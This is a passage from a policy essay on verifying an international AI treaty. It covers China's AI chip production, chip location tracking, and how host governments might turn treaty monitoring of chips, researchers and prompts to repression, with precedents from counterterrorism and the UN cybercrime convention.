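Licences create records, which a treaty body could use. At present, however, only the American government sees them.

### What China makes for itself

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, made 800,000 of them in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. They are slower than Nvidia's, so the 2026 output will provide about as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the total computing power Nvidia will ship. But Epoch AI reported earlier in the year that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper, after American export controls interrupted Nvidia's sales.

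Much of Huawei's "domestic" output has contained foreign parts. A teardown of its best chip of 2025 found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Chinese firms had stockpiled some 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before American controls took effect, and Huawei had bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo. Although TSMC operates in an open society under close American scrutiny, it didn't find out in time that its customer was Huawei.

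The stockpile should run out in 2026, which ought to tighten foreign suppliers' control. But Huawei has already found a partial substitute. The table breaks down its expected 2026 output by type of memory. The right-hand column is Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips of each model, multiplied by that model's rated speed.

| Memory | Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
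| Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 510,000 | 370,000 |

More than half of the computing power in Huawei's 2026 output may therefore need no foreign memory. Huawei designed its slower-memory chips for one stage of answering users' requests, and they are probably less useful for training.

Chinese chips have generally been harder to train models on than their rated speed suggests. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. TechNode (2026) reported in September that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer chips in Inner Mongolia to run models, not train them. The difficulty of training on Chinese chips could somewhat reassure an inspector, but it depends on software that Huawei is working hard to improve.

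Making the processors themselves is less of a constraint. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, conservatively estimated in 2025 that SMIC, China's main advanced chip manufacturer, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 80,000 a month by the end of 2027. Huawei would need no more than 20,000 wafers a month to make millions of processors.

### How long the suppliers' advantage lasts

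Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. American controls keep EUV machines out of China, and without them SMIC can't match the density of TSMC's circuits. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen, but a prototype is much less developed than a production machine, and Epoch AI doubts that Chinese EUV machines will matter before 2030.

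China's memory production may improve sooner. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, used about 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at the end of 2025, and analysts expect 100,000 by the end of 2028. *Escape Velocity*, by the technology consultancy Futurum, is more optimistic and puts China one product cycle behind in HBM. Huawei is also developing its own memory and considering exports to countries such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If those exports grew, American suppliers would know less about computing in other countries too.

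A country could make far fewer chips than Nvidia and still make enough to violate a treaty. Epoch AI's central estimate is that Huawei could make just under a million H100 equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM. That is about 1% of Nvidia's output, but it would be enough for nearly ten clusters of 100,000 H100s a year, and a country would need only one to cheat.

The next table shows how the error in counting Huawei's output would grow if outsiders could estimate it only to within 25%. The 2030 row uses a rough scenario from Epoch AI that is deliberately optimistic about Chinese memory.

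| Year | Huawei's output, H100 equivalents | 25% error, in clusters of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 880,000 | 2 |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | About 1 million | 2 or 3 |
| 2030, optimistic case | 12–18 million | 30–45 |

The limit that foreign suppliers place on China's hidden stock of chips might loosen only slowly until about 2028. But if Chinese memory production grew as fast as the optimistic case assumes, that limit could be almost useless by 2030. Inspectors would then need access to the Chinese factories, much as American inspectors once watched the gate at Votkinsk. Advanced chip factories are few, huge and expensive, which would make them easier to monitor, but China would have to consent to monitoring on its soil.

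American officials have overestimated the advantage of controlling a key material before. During the Second World War, the United States and Britain tried to buy up the world's best uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it lacked good ore. But the Soviet Union seized uranium in Germany, gained mines in Czechoslovakia and East Germany, and tested a bomb in 1949.

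Chip factories are much harder to copy than uranium mines, and China has been trying to copy them for decades. But Groves mistakenly treated a shortage as permanent when his rival had a strong reason to end it.

### What a treaty could freeze

A treaty could make use of the present supply bottlenecks, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) warn that these are likely to loosen the longer governments wait. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they drafted a treaty that would locate existing chips, record new ones as factories make them, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 equivalents outside monitored sites.

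A registry that recorded every new chip from now on would soon cover most of the world's computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of chips sold worldwide grows 2.5 times a year. If the total stock grew at the same rate, the chips that exist today would make up 40% of it in a year and 16% in two. But those older chips would remain, and 100,000 undeclared H100s could still finish the forbidden run in a month.

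Governments could also halt growth by limiting the production of chips or chipmaking equipment. A freeze on equipment would need to cover more than EUV machines, because Huawei plans to get around its lack of them by stacking layers of circuits, first in phone chips from 2026 and then in AI chips from 2030. Most machines for bonding these layers fall outside American export controls. Besi, a Dutch company that leads the market for one type of bonding machine, made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year.

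Suppliers would lose a lot of money in a freeze. Three large American toolmakers (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) each made more than 30% of their sales in China in their 2025 financial years, according to KrASIA. It also reported that China's direct imports of American chipmaking tools had fallen by more than a third, to about $2 billion, while Chinese buyers obtained others through Southeast Asia. Any freeze would therefore need the cooperation of countries that profit from the trade, and ideally of China.

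The terms of a freeze would look very unequal to China. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and 10% to China. A treaty that stopped production at today's levels would make that gap permanent, and one that stopped only the sale of tools to China would widen it.

In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, but meant to keep its own bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused and went on building a bomb. Chinese negotiators would probably see the same flaw in a chip freeze unless the United States also gave something up, for example by accepting a cap that affected its own companies first.

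### Chips that report where they are

Suppliers could track a chip after they sell it. In the simplest scheme, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The nearest part of China is about 2,000 kilometres away. A smuggler who delays the answer can only make the chip seem further from the server than it is.

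Location verification works best for showing that chips sold to Malaysia have stayed out of China. It is less informative when a chip never responds, because the owner may have hidden it, unplugged it or thrown it away, and inspectors can't tell which remotely. Someone might also extract the chip's secret key and use it to make another device respond in its place. Inspectors can't tell from a chip's location what it is computing. Suppliers would also need to install the feature in advance, and it wouldn't cover Huawei's chips unless Huawei agreed.

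In May 2025, American legislators introduced a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on July 31, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let the company resume sales of its H20 chip. The regulator mentioned the American calls for tracking and asked Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in the H20, meaning hidden features for tracking a chip or shutting it down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and that adding them would help hackers. It later developed optional software that can check a chip's location.

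The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, and it had other reasons to discourage Chinese companies from buying the H20. Beijing wants them to use Huawei's chips.

But the suspicion had some basis. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 described American intelligence officers intercepting network equipment on its way to customers and fitting it with bugs. Two weeks after the regulator questioned Nvidia, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. Sastry and colleagues had already discussed remote enforcement through hardware, which could in principle stop a chip from running a forbidden job.

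Such a system looks like foreign control to Beijing. A chip that reports its position to an American company would help the United States map Chinese computing, including sites it might want to attack. If the company could also switch the chip off, an American president might order it to do so during a crisis over Taiwan. In such a crisis, China could put little trust in a promise to use the switch only against treaty violations.

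American officials reason the same way about Chinese equipment. Congress has set aside nearly $5 billion to help small telephone companies remove Huawei and ZTE hardware, largely for fear that China could use it to spy or disrupt the network. American officials would presumably reject a treaty that required American laboratories to run on chips containing Chinese keys. Hardware that both sides helped to design and test might be acceptable, but nobody has built it yet.

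### More assurance and a harder negotiation

In the earlier example, 10% of violations escaped detection in the open state and 20% in the closed one under the same inspections. Suppose supply records gave outsiders an independent 50% chance of catching a violation in the closed state that had escaped everything else. The chance of escape there would fall from 20% to 10%, which would eliminate the closed state's concealment advantage.

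A 50% chance of detection may be too low for a cluster of a million chips, but it is probably too high for one of 100,000, because the errors in today's public estimates are several times larger than a cluster of that size. American intelligence agencies and Nvidia have better records, so they may already do better than the public figures suggest.

Control of the chip supply chain gives extra assurance mainly to the United States and its allies. China can't inspect Nvidia's sales to American customers or TSMC's production records. It would also have more chips to count than the United States would. If Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide is right, about 14 million would be in the United States. A 1% error would be 140,000 H100 equivalents, more than enough for a secret cluster. To give China equal assurance, American companies would have to show Chinese inspectors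 their orders, including some from the Pentagon.

Supplier control also changes each government's incentives. An American president who believes that export controls will keep China behind has less reason to accept limits on American companies. A Chinese leader who expects to depend on American chips for years has a strong reason to fund a domestic industry, even an inefficient one, before signing anything, and every tightening of the controls strengthens that reason.

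Foreign suppliers can best limit China's hidden stock of chips now, but a freeze now would hold China at about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. By the time Chinese factories could make enough chips to support a deal between rough equals, those suppliers' records would be much less useful for estimating how many chips China had.

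## How a host government could turn monitoring to its own use

As foreign suppliers' records become less useful, inspectors will need more evidence from equipment, files and people inside the country they are checking. That country's government can get to all of these. It could use the monitoring system for its own purposes, such as watching critics, or keep the system from detecting something it wants to hide.

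### What each mechanism would record

A secret police force would get little from most data about machines but a great deal from data about people. The table lists the data from least to most useful. The order is a judgement and depends on how low a treaty sets its thresholds.

| Mechanism | What it records | Who in the host country would hold it | Worth to a security service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Number, type and location of chips | Data centre owners, a ministry | Very low |
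| Power readings | How hard a site is working | The operator, the grid company | Very low |
| Cloud customer identities | Who rents large amounts of computing | Cloud companies, a regulator | Low, unless the threshold is low |
| Workload logs | What the chips ran, sometimes with code and data | The operator, perhaps a national agency | Moderate to high |
| Registers of researchers | Names, employers, fields and job changes | A national agency | High |
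| Interviews and tips | Who said what, and who asked to talk | Any official present | Very high for those who talk |
| Prompt screening | What users ask AI systems | AI companies, a national agency | Very high for almost everyone |

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, each government would file a register of its chip clusters, with locations, serial numbers and network links, and update it every 90 days. The entry for a 20,000-chip data centre in Guizhou, for example, would reveal nothing about anyone's politics, and neither would power readings. The readings might show when the chips were busy, and perhaps whether they were training a model or answering users' requests.

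Lower thresholds make the same data more personal. The draft's register would cover any cluster larger than 16 H100s, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A university department or an independent media company might own such a cluster. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 16 chips draw about as much power as 18 American homes, so officials looking for undeclared clusters in electricity records would have to go through the bills of small businesses.

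Identity checks on cloud customers have the same problem. Sastry and colleagues suggest checking only direct buyers of very large amounts of computing. In early 2024, the computing for a training run of 10^26 operations cost at least $100 million, so the check would have affected only large companies. At the same price per operation, a run of 10^22 operations, the draft treaty's threshold for monitoring, would cost about $10,000, and a rule that identified everyone who spent that much would include graduate students.

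Workload logs range from a total of chip-hours to a full record of what the chips did. For any training run above 10^22 operations, Scher and colleagues would have the government report all the code and training data. Suppose a university trained a speech recogniser on recorded conversations in a minority language. Their draft would stop the treaty body's staff from copying the recordings, but the university's own government would presumably already have collected them in order to report them.

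Engineers hope to build chips that could prove a run was legal without exposing its contents. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates that technology as still needing research, and rates cloud records, power monitoring and physical inspection as ready for use. If governments signed a treaty soon, someone would have to examine code and data directly, or inspectors would have to do without that evidence.

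A register of researchers identifies individuals by design, so a government that feared losing its engineers could use it to decide whose passports to take. Under the draft, each government would have an agency keep in touch with researchers who work close to banned subjects and penalise those who do banned research. The treaty body could also track the researchers' employment. Scher lists stronger measures, including monitoring software on work computers and offices where staff may not bring their phones.

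Interviews are riskier for the people who take part. A staff list shows the police where an engineer works, but a record of her interview may show them that she was willing to contradict her employer. Better lie detection would increase that risk. Scher proposes sponsoring research into it, while *Verifying International Agreements on AI* declines to recommend developing it because of the potential for abuse. The second position seems wiser, because a lie detector that worked on engineers would work on everybody, and the police would have more uses for it than inspectors would.

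Of Scher's 28 mechanisms, automated screening of all AI prompts and responses would probably affect the most people. It would be meant to catch anyone using AI for banned research. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026) recounts an incident that suggests how revealing this text can be. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts linked to China whose users had asked ChatGPT to debug a tool for spotting human rights demonstrations on social media. OpenAI could see what they were doing because it had their prompts, and a security service with the same access could look for the demonstrators.

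### How monitoring could spread from machines to people

Governments could avoid most of these dangers by monitoring only very large computers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months and suggests that this limit helps prevent government overreach.

The limit may be hard to keep. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a treaty that began by monitoring clusters of 10,000 chips would have to monitor clusters of 16 after about six years, and single chips two and a half years later, to keep detecting models of the same ability.

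To prevent this, their draft would restrict research into more efficient methods. If that worked, governments could go longer without monitoring small computers, but they would have to monitor researchers instead. How many depends on who counts as a researcher. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They think millions of people, perhaps tens of millions, have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

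Automation could reduce the number of researchers worth watching, and Scher points out that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. But an AI agent doing research and a teenager asking for homework help may use the same data centre, and a screening program would have to read both sets of requests to tell them apart.

### Monitoring systems that served other purposes

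The evidence on misuse has to come from systems built for other purposes, some much closer to treaty monitoring than others.

China's Covid health codes are a clear case of a government misusing its own monitoring system. The codes appeared on people's phones, and a red one barred its owner from trains and public buildings. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou gave red codes to 1,317 customers of rural banks that had frozen their deposits. Many of the customers had been planning to protest. After an outcry on Chinese social media, the city punished five officials. The codes resemble treaty monitoring in that officials introduced them for a purpose most people supported. But a chip register, unlike the codes, would not track the whole population or stop anyone from travelling.

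Refugee registration in Bangladesh is a closer parallel to treaty monitoring in how the data moved. From 2018, the UN refugee agency and the Bangladeshi government jointly registered Rohingya refugees, who had fled attacks by Myanmar's army. In 2021, Human Rights Watch reported that Bangladesh had given Myanmar the details of at least 830,000 of them so that Myanmar could decide whom to take back. Nearly all the refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed said nobody had told them their details would be shared with Myanmar. The UN agency replied that it had asked refugees for their consent.

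An international body helped collect the refugees' data, and the host received a copy, which it then gave to the government the refugees feared most. Something similar could happen under an AI treaty if its secretariat shared personal records with member governments. Engineers would be in a stronger position than the refugees, who needed to register to get aid.

Data can also outlive the government that agreed to collect it. American forces in Afghanistan used handheld devices to record the irises and fingerprints of suspects and of Afghans who worked with them. The Taliban captured some of these devices when they took power in August 2021, along with the old government's personnel files. It is unclear how much they have used either. In 2022, German researchers bought a similar American device on eBay and found records of 2,632 people on it. A military occupation is a poor model for a treaty,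 but Scher and colleagues expect the halt they propose might have to last decades, and many governments would change in that time.

The Greek phone-tapping affair involved technology much like the monitoring features proposed for AI chips. In August 2004, the month of the Athens Olympics, someone began tapping about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including the prime minister's. Ericsson had built a wiretapping function for police use into the network's switches. Vodafone had not bought the software to manage it, but intruders turned the function on with a hidden program that left no trace in the company's usual records. Ericsson found the program in March 2005 while looking into undelivered text messages. An unused monitoring feature in a chip could be vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

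In the United States, a 1994 law requires telephone companies to ensure that their networks can be wiretapped under a court order. In 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into systems used for these wiretaps. American agencies later confirmed that the hackers had copied some information about law enforcement requests. Such requests could reveal which suspected spies the FBI was watching. China denied involvement. Sastry and colleagues warn that monitoring compute could similarly concentrate valuable information.

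Foreign intruders carried out Salt Typhoon, and Greek investigators suspected foreign intruders in the phone tapping too, so these cases are weak evidence about what a host government would do. They do suggest that a treaty body could keep every promise it made about its data and still have the data stolen.

### Silent stations and missing cameras

A government with a secret AI project would want inspectors to see less. On August 8, 2019, an explosion at a Russian navy test range on the White Sea killed five nuclear specialists. American officials said Russia had been recovering a nuclear-powered missile. Within five days, four Russian stations that sample the air for radioactive particles had stopped sending data to Vienna.

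The stations belong to an international network for detecting nuclear tests, but Russia runs the ones on its territory. The network's head said the operators had reported communication problems. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary, since the treaty banning all nuclear tests was not in force. By August 20, two of the stations were working again and sending the missing readings.

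If each station were offline 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of all four being offline at once would be about 1 in 160,000. A shared fault could make this much more likely, and outsiders could not rule one out. An AI inspectorate would face the same uncertainty if monitors stopped reporting from several data centres in one country. The gap in Russia's data did not hide the explosion, because vibration and low-frequency sound had already reached stations elsewhere.

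Iran was more open about using monitoring for its own ends. The 2015 nuclear deal had given the IAEA extra cameras at Iranian sites. In February 2021, Iran let the cameras keep filming but withheld the recordings, promising to hand them over if the United States lifted sanctions. In June 2022, after the agency's board criticised it, Iran removed 27 cameras. The agency could no longer track how many centrifuges Iran was making, and it has said it cannot fully reconstruct the missing history. In July 2025, after Israeli and American air strikes on its nuclear sites, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and inspectors left the country. Iranian officials had accused the agency of helping their enemies, which it denied.

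AI inspectors who returned after such a gap could recount the chips if they had a full list of serial numbers. But they might never learn what the chips had been used for in the meantime, and a month could be long enough for a forbidden training run. The draft treaty would require operators to switch off hardware that inspectors could no longer monitor adequately. Inspectors would then check that it stayed off, which they could do only if the host still let them in.

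A host might also be able to block an inspection legally. Under the draft treaty, challenge inspections of suspected sites need unanimous approval from an executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore veto an inspection on its own territory. The other country would learn something from the veto, but it might be vetoing inspections too.

### Could enforcing a halt lead to lasting tyranny?

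Some opponents of a pause in AI development argue that a global authority strong enough to enforce one would make permanent worldwide tyranny more likely. They say such tyranny could be as bad as the disaster the pause is meant to prevent.

*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* supports this argument by contrasting AI chips with uranium. Large quantities of uranium have two main uses, bombs and electricity, so governments can control the metal without monitoring who uses the electricity. AI chips have countless legitimate uses, and telling these apart from forbidden ones requires looking at what users do. Its author, who advised the US government on chip export controls, spent months searching for a technical way to avoid this and concluded that there probably wasn't one. The author still supports some export controls and identity checks.

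A government that controlled the chips could also decide which AI systems people may use. One of Scher's mechanisms would make chips run only approved models. China already requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and such chips could extend that rule to private machines. If people came to need AI for most kinds of work, this would give the government enormous power even if it never read their prompts.

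The usual argument that oversight of large-scale compute would affect few people is convincing for a treaty that counts chips and identifies only the biggest cloud customers, but not for one that screens prompts. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data centre AI chips made up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022. But one data centre can serve millions of users, so the number of chips is a poor measure of how many people a rule affects. They also accept that compute governance could entrench authoritarian regimes, and that consumer hardware may become harder to exclude.

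Scher and colleagues also concede that officials could abuse parts of their plan, including the tracking of researchers, but argue that racing ahead is more dangerous. They say that if a company built a superintelligent AI that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This is a serious point for anyone who thinks such an AI may arrive soon. But their draft covers clusters of 17 chips and restricts research, so its defenders can't also claim that hardly anyone would notice it.

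Suppose, using invented figures, that a halt cut the risk of human extinction from 10% to 4% but raised the risk of lasting tyranny from 3% to 6%. The halt would be worthwhile unless tyranny were more than twice as bad as extinction. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* suggests that tyranny could be worse than no future at all, because it might involve vast suffering. If Scher and colleagues are right that a race carries the greater risk of tyranny, a halt would instead reduce both risks.

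Washington and Beijing might ignore each other's repression as long as all the chips were accounted for. That seems more likely than the rise of a single world tyrant, since the treaty gives each government a veto over the other.

### How much a treaty would add

A treaty strengthens a police state only if it gives the police something they lack, and police in China lack little. People there must show identification to buy a SIM card or a train ticket, and network operators must keep logs for at least six months and help the police. Hussain describes two larger systems. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform, used in Xinjiang, links identity cards to physical characteristics and looks for behaviour that the authorities consider a sign of instability. Sharp Eyes combines surveillance cameras with number-plate readers and maps.

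Suppose a treaty register listed 10,000 Chinese AI engineers, and the police already had 95% of the information in it. The register would give them the equivalent of 500 new entries. In a country with 300 engineers and a weaker police force that had only 30% of the information, it would give them the equivalent of 210. These numbers are made up, but they suggest that the countries where the largest share of a register would be new to the police may also have the fewest people to list.

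In a small state, the equipment and training that come with monitoring might matter more than the data. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that Ugandan security officers could not get into the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, an opposition politician, until technicians from Huawei helped them. Huawei denied it. A treaty that taught a small state's officials to analyse network traffic could give them skills they would also use outside data centres.

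Even in China, a new monitoring system could add to the state's surveillance powers. The police in Zhengzhou already had cameras and identity checks, but the health codes let officials keep protesters off trains without sending anyone to stop them. An AI treaty would probably help the government most if it exposed the names of people who had talked to inspectors. Chinese security services can already find out where an engineer lives, but they can't easily tell which engineers are ready to report a secret project to foreigners.

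The treaty could also give Beijing information about people outside China. Under the draft, the technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. It is also supposed to protect privacy in its reports on researchers, and it is hard to see how it could do both. If the shared files included information on American researchers, China would obtain a list of Chinese-born engineers in California and their employers. Chinese police have pressured the relatives of critics abroad, and such a list would help them find more people to pressure.

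In a democracy, the police may have the technical ability to watch people but lack the legal power. A law to carry out the treaty might give them some of that power, and a later government could use it for other purposes. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems used for surveillance, policing or military targeting in countries including the United States, the Netherlands, Russia and China. They found the same features enabling repression in democracies and autocracies, in varying combinations, although they had expected these features to differ greatly between types of government. The shared features included agencies' reuse of official data for law enforcement or political punishment.

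Sania and colleagues compared six systems that outsiders had already documented, so their comparison can't show how often monitoring is put to other uses. One of the six is Flock Safety's network of number-plate cameras, which American towns bought largely to find stolen cars and solve local crimes. In 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that local police had also been searching it on behalf of federal immigration officers.

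## How international security duties have been used to justify repression

A treaty can also help a repressive government without giving it any data or equipment. Treaties oblige governments to pass laws, and a government that wants to jail its critics can claim that an international body required the law it used.

The closest precedents come from counterterrorism, where international bodies have ordered states to criminalise or monitor certain activities but left them to define those activities, usually because the members could not agree on a definition. These bodies have rewarded what they could count, such as new laws and frozen bank accounts, and have rarely punished a government for going too far.

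A simple model shows why that matters. Suppose an official must decide whether to freeze a charity's bank account. She loses m if she spares a charity that finances terrorists, and c if she freezes the account of an innocent one. If p is the chance that the charity is guilty, freezing is the safer choice for her when pm > (1 − p)c, which means when

p > c ÷ (c + m).

Suppose an official must decide whether to freeze a suspect's account. If freezing an innocent person's account is as bad for her as leaving a guilty person's account open, she freezes it only when guilt is more likely than innocence. If international pressure makes leaving a guilty person's account open 99 times as bad for her as freezing an innocent person's, she freezes any account with more than a 1% chance of guilt. She may not want to repress anyone, but a colleague who does can apply the same rule and appear merely careful.

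### Terrorism without a definition

On September 28, 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1373* (2001) ordered every state to make terrorist acts serious crimes and to freeze terrorists' assets without delay. The vote was unanimous (UN, 2001). Governments had 90 days to report what they had done, and a new committee would monitor the results.

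The resolution does not define terrorism, and it mentions human rights only once, in a paragraph on screening asylum seekers. It also calls on states not to accept claims of political motivation as grounds for refusing to extradite an alleged terrorist, which could put dissidents at risk if their governments call them terrorists. The committee's first chairman, the British ambassador Jeremy Greenstock, told the Council in January 2002 that monitoring human rights law was outside the committee's mandate. In later resolutions the Council told states to respect human rights, and in 2004 it described terrorism more narrowly, but by then many governments had written their own definitions.

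Human Rights Watch counted 140 countries that passed or revised counter-terrorism laws between the September 11 attacks and 2012. More than 130 of the laws used vague terms such as "public order" without defining them. An Ethiopian court used the country's 2009 law to sentence the journalist Eskinder Nega to 18 years in prison after he wrote about whether the Arab Spring might spread there. Prime Minister Meles Zenawi told parliament that his government had copied the law word for word from Western models. In 2014, Saudi Arabia's interior ministry listed calling for atheist thought as a terrorist act.

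Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then the UN's independent expert on human rights and counter-terrorism, collected evidence of such cases from around the world. She told the General Assembly in *Impact of counter-terrorism measures on civil society and civic space* (Ní Aoláin, 2023) that 35% of the submissions to her study alleged arbitrary detention, 27% torture or ill-treatment, and 16% extrajudicial killings. These figures show that the abuse occurs in every region, but not how often counter-terrorism laws lead to it, because civil society groups sent 78 of the 110 submissions and a group with nothing to complain about had little reason to write. Courts sometimes stopped the abuse. According to the study, judges in Honduras, India, Kenya, Niger and Tunisia freed or acquitted human rights defenders.

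### Charities and the grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, told governments in October 2001 to stop terrorists from using charities. This standard, now Recommendation 8, isn't legally binding, but banks consult FATF's published "grey list" of countries with weak controls. Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated in an International Monetary Fund working paper that being on the list reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. FATF has no comparable penalty for governments that control their charities too tightly.

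Recommendation 8 now calls for measures in proportion to the risk. By November 2021, assessors had found only six of 118 jurisdictions fully compliant, according to Ní Aoláin. Some of the others may have regulated charities too little, so the number doesn't measure repression. But she also found that governments seldom assessed the risk properly, and that many treated the whole sector as dangerous without evidence. Some banned or taxed foreign donations, which especially harms women's and minority groups because they have few donors at home. Banks also closed charities' accounts or delayed their transfers.

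Turkey's response to FATF is a worrying example because its stated purpose was close to arms control. In December 2020, a year after a critical FATF evaluation, Turkey's parliament passed a law whose title concerned the financing of weapons of mass destruction, though most of its provisions dealt with other matters. One let the interior minister suspend charity officials who faced terrorism charges, which Turkey had brought against thousands of its critics. FATF still put Turkey on its grey list in October 2021, while warning it not to disrupt legitimate charities, and removed it in 2024.

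FATF took nearly 15 years to correct its wording. In 2016 it dropped the claim that charities were "particularly vulnerable" to terrorist abuse, and in 2023 it revised the recommendation again to discourage excessive rules.

### Passenger data and wanted notices

Resolution 2396, which the Security Council adopted in December 2017, requires states to collect and analyse airline booking records, to develop systems for collecting biometric data such as fingerprints, and to build watch lists of known and suspected terrorists. Unlike the 2001 resolution, it requires states to follow human rights law in doing so, but each state still decides who counts as a suspected terrorist. The UN offers governments free software for analysing the booking records.

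Few documented abuses have been traced to this resolution, perhaps because travellers stopped at a border seldom learn which database flagged them. Screening produces many errors even when governments use it honestly. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice noted that at least five out of six people flagged by automated screening of European bookings in 2018 and 2019 were found on human review to have been flagged by mistake. The court also ended the practice of keeping every passenger's data for five years, a protection that travellers in a closed society can't expect from a judge.

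Interpol passes requests between the world's police forces, which gives governments a reach abroad that they would otherwise lack. It doesn't oblige states to criminalise anything. A red notice asks police everywhere to find someone and, if their law allows, arrest the person pending extradition. Interpol issued about 1,400 red notices in 2001 and more than 12,000 in 2023. Its constitution strictly forbids it from handling political cases.

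In November 2018, Thai police arrested Hakeem al-Araibi on an Interpol red notice that Bahrain had obtained. Al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer, had criticised his country's rulers and won asylum in Australia. Interpol withdrew the notice within days, but Thailand held him for 76 days. Morocco arrested Yidiresi Aishan, a Uyghur computer engineer, in July 2021 on a red notice that China had requested on terrorism grounds. Interpol cancelled the notice the next month, but Morocco kept him in prison until 2025.

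Interpol now checks requests before publishing them, and the checks have some effect. In 2021, a Turkish official complained that Interpol had refused 773 requests for alleged followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen. But police can keep holding someone after the reason for the arrest is gone, as happened to Aishan.

### The cybercrime convention

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, the newest case, has no record of abuse yet because it is not in force. It opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025 and needs 40 ratifications to take effect. According to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026), 96 countries had signed it by December 4, 2026, but only three had ratified it. The United States has neither signed nor ratified it.

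*United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, the entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, identifies the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. All three opted out of the clause that lets another member take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. Many governments do this with UN treaties, so it isn't proof of bad intent. Qatar also declined to be bound by the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, which are among the convention's most popular parts. It made no reservation about the surveillance powers.

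Russia first proposed the treaty and wanted it to cover far more crimes. According to the headline of Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, Moscow also asked for it to cover "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities", but it ended up covering hacking and fraud. Other governments therefore narrowed the list of crimes a great deal, which is encouraging for anyone drafting an AI treaty.

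They were less successful with the investigative powers. The treaty text, published as the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), requires members to apply these powers when collecting electronic evidence "of any criminal offence". If insulting the president is a crime, a text message that insults him is electronic evidence. Police must be able to order anyone who understands a computer system to help them search it. Members must also help each other gather evidence of "serious crime", which means any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years, so a government can turn a speech offence into a serious crime by raising its maximum sentence to four years.

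The convention does have safeguards. One article rules out reading it as permission to suppress human rights, and a member may refuse a foreign request that looks like political persecution. That right of refusal could protect an exile in Sweden from a request by his former government, but it doesn't protect his brother at home, because the convention leaves the details of judicial review and other limits to domestic law.

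Members have also failed to agree on whether outsiders may observe. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that talks in January 2026 broke down over the role of civil society groups, and that some proposals would restrict references to the situation in specific countries. Such restrictions would make it hard for these groups to report abuses in those countries. Another meeting in January 2027 will consider a protocol, which Propp sees as an opening for Russia to widen the treaty.

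### Did the duties cause the repression?

Many of these governments were already inclined to repression. China began its "Strike Hard" campaign in Xinjiang in 1996. After September 2001, it presented Uyghur separatism as part of global terrorism, and in 2002 the Security Council put a Uyghur group on its sanctions list. FES's *Global Study* (2023), a notice by a German political foundation, refers to states that have used the UN's reputation to "blue-wash" questionable counter-terrorism. Ní Aoláin likewise describes the Council's resolutions as providing cover.

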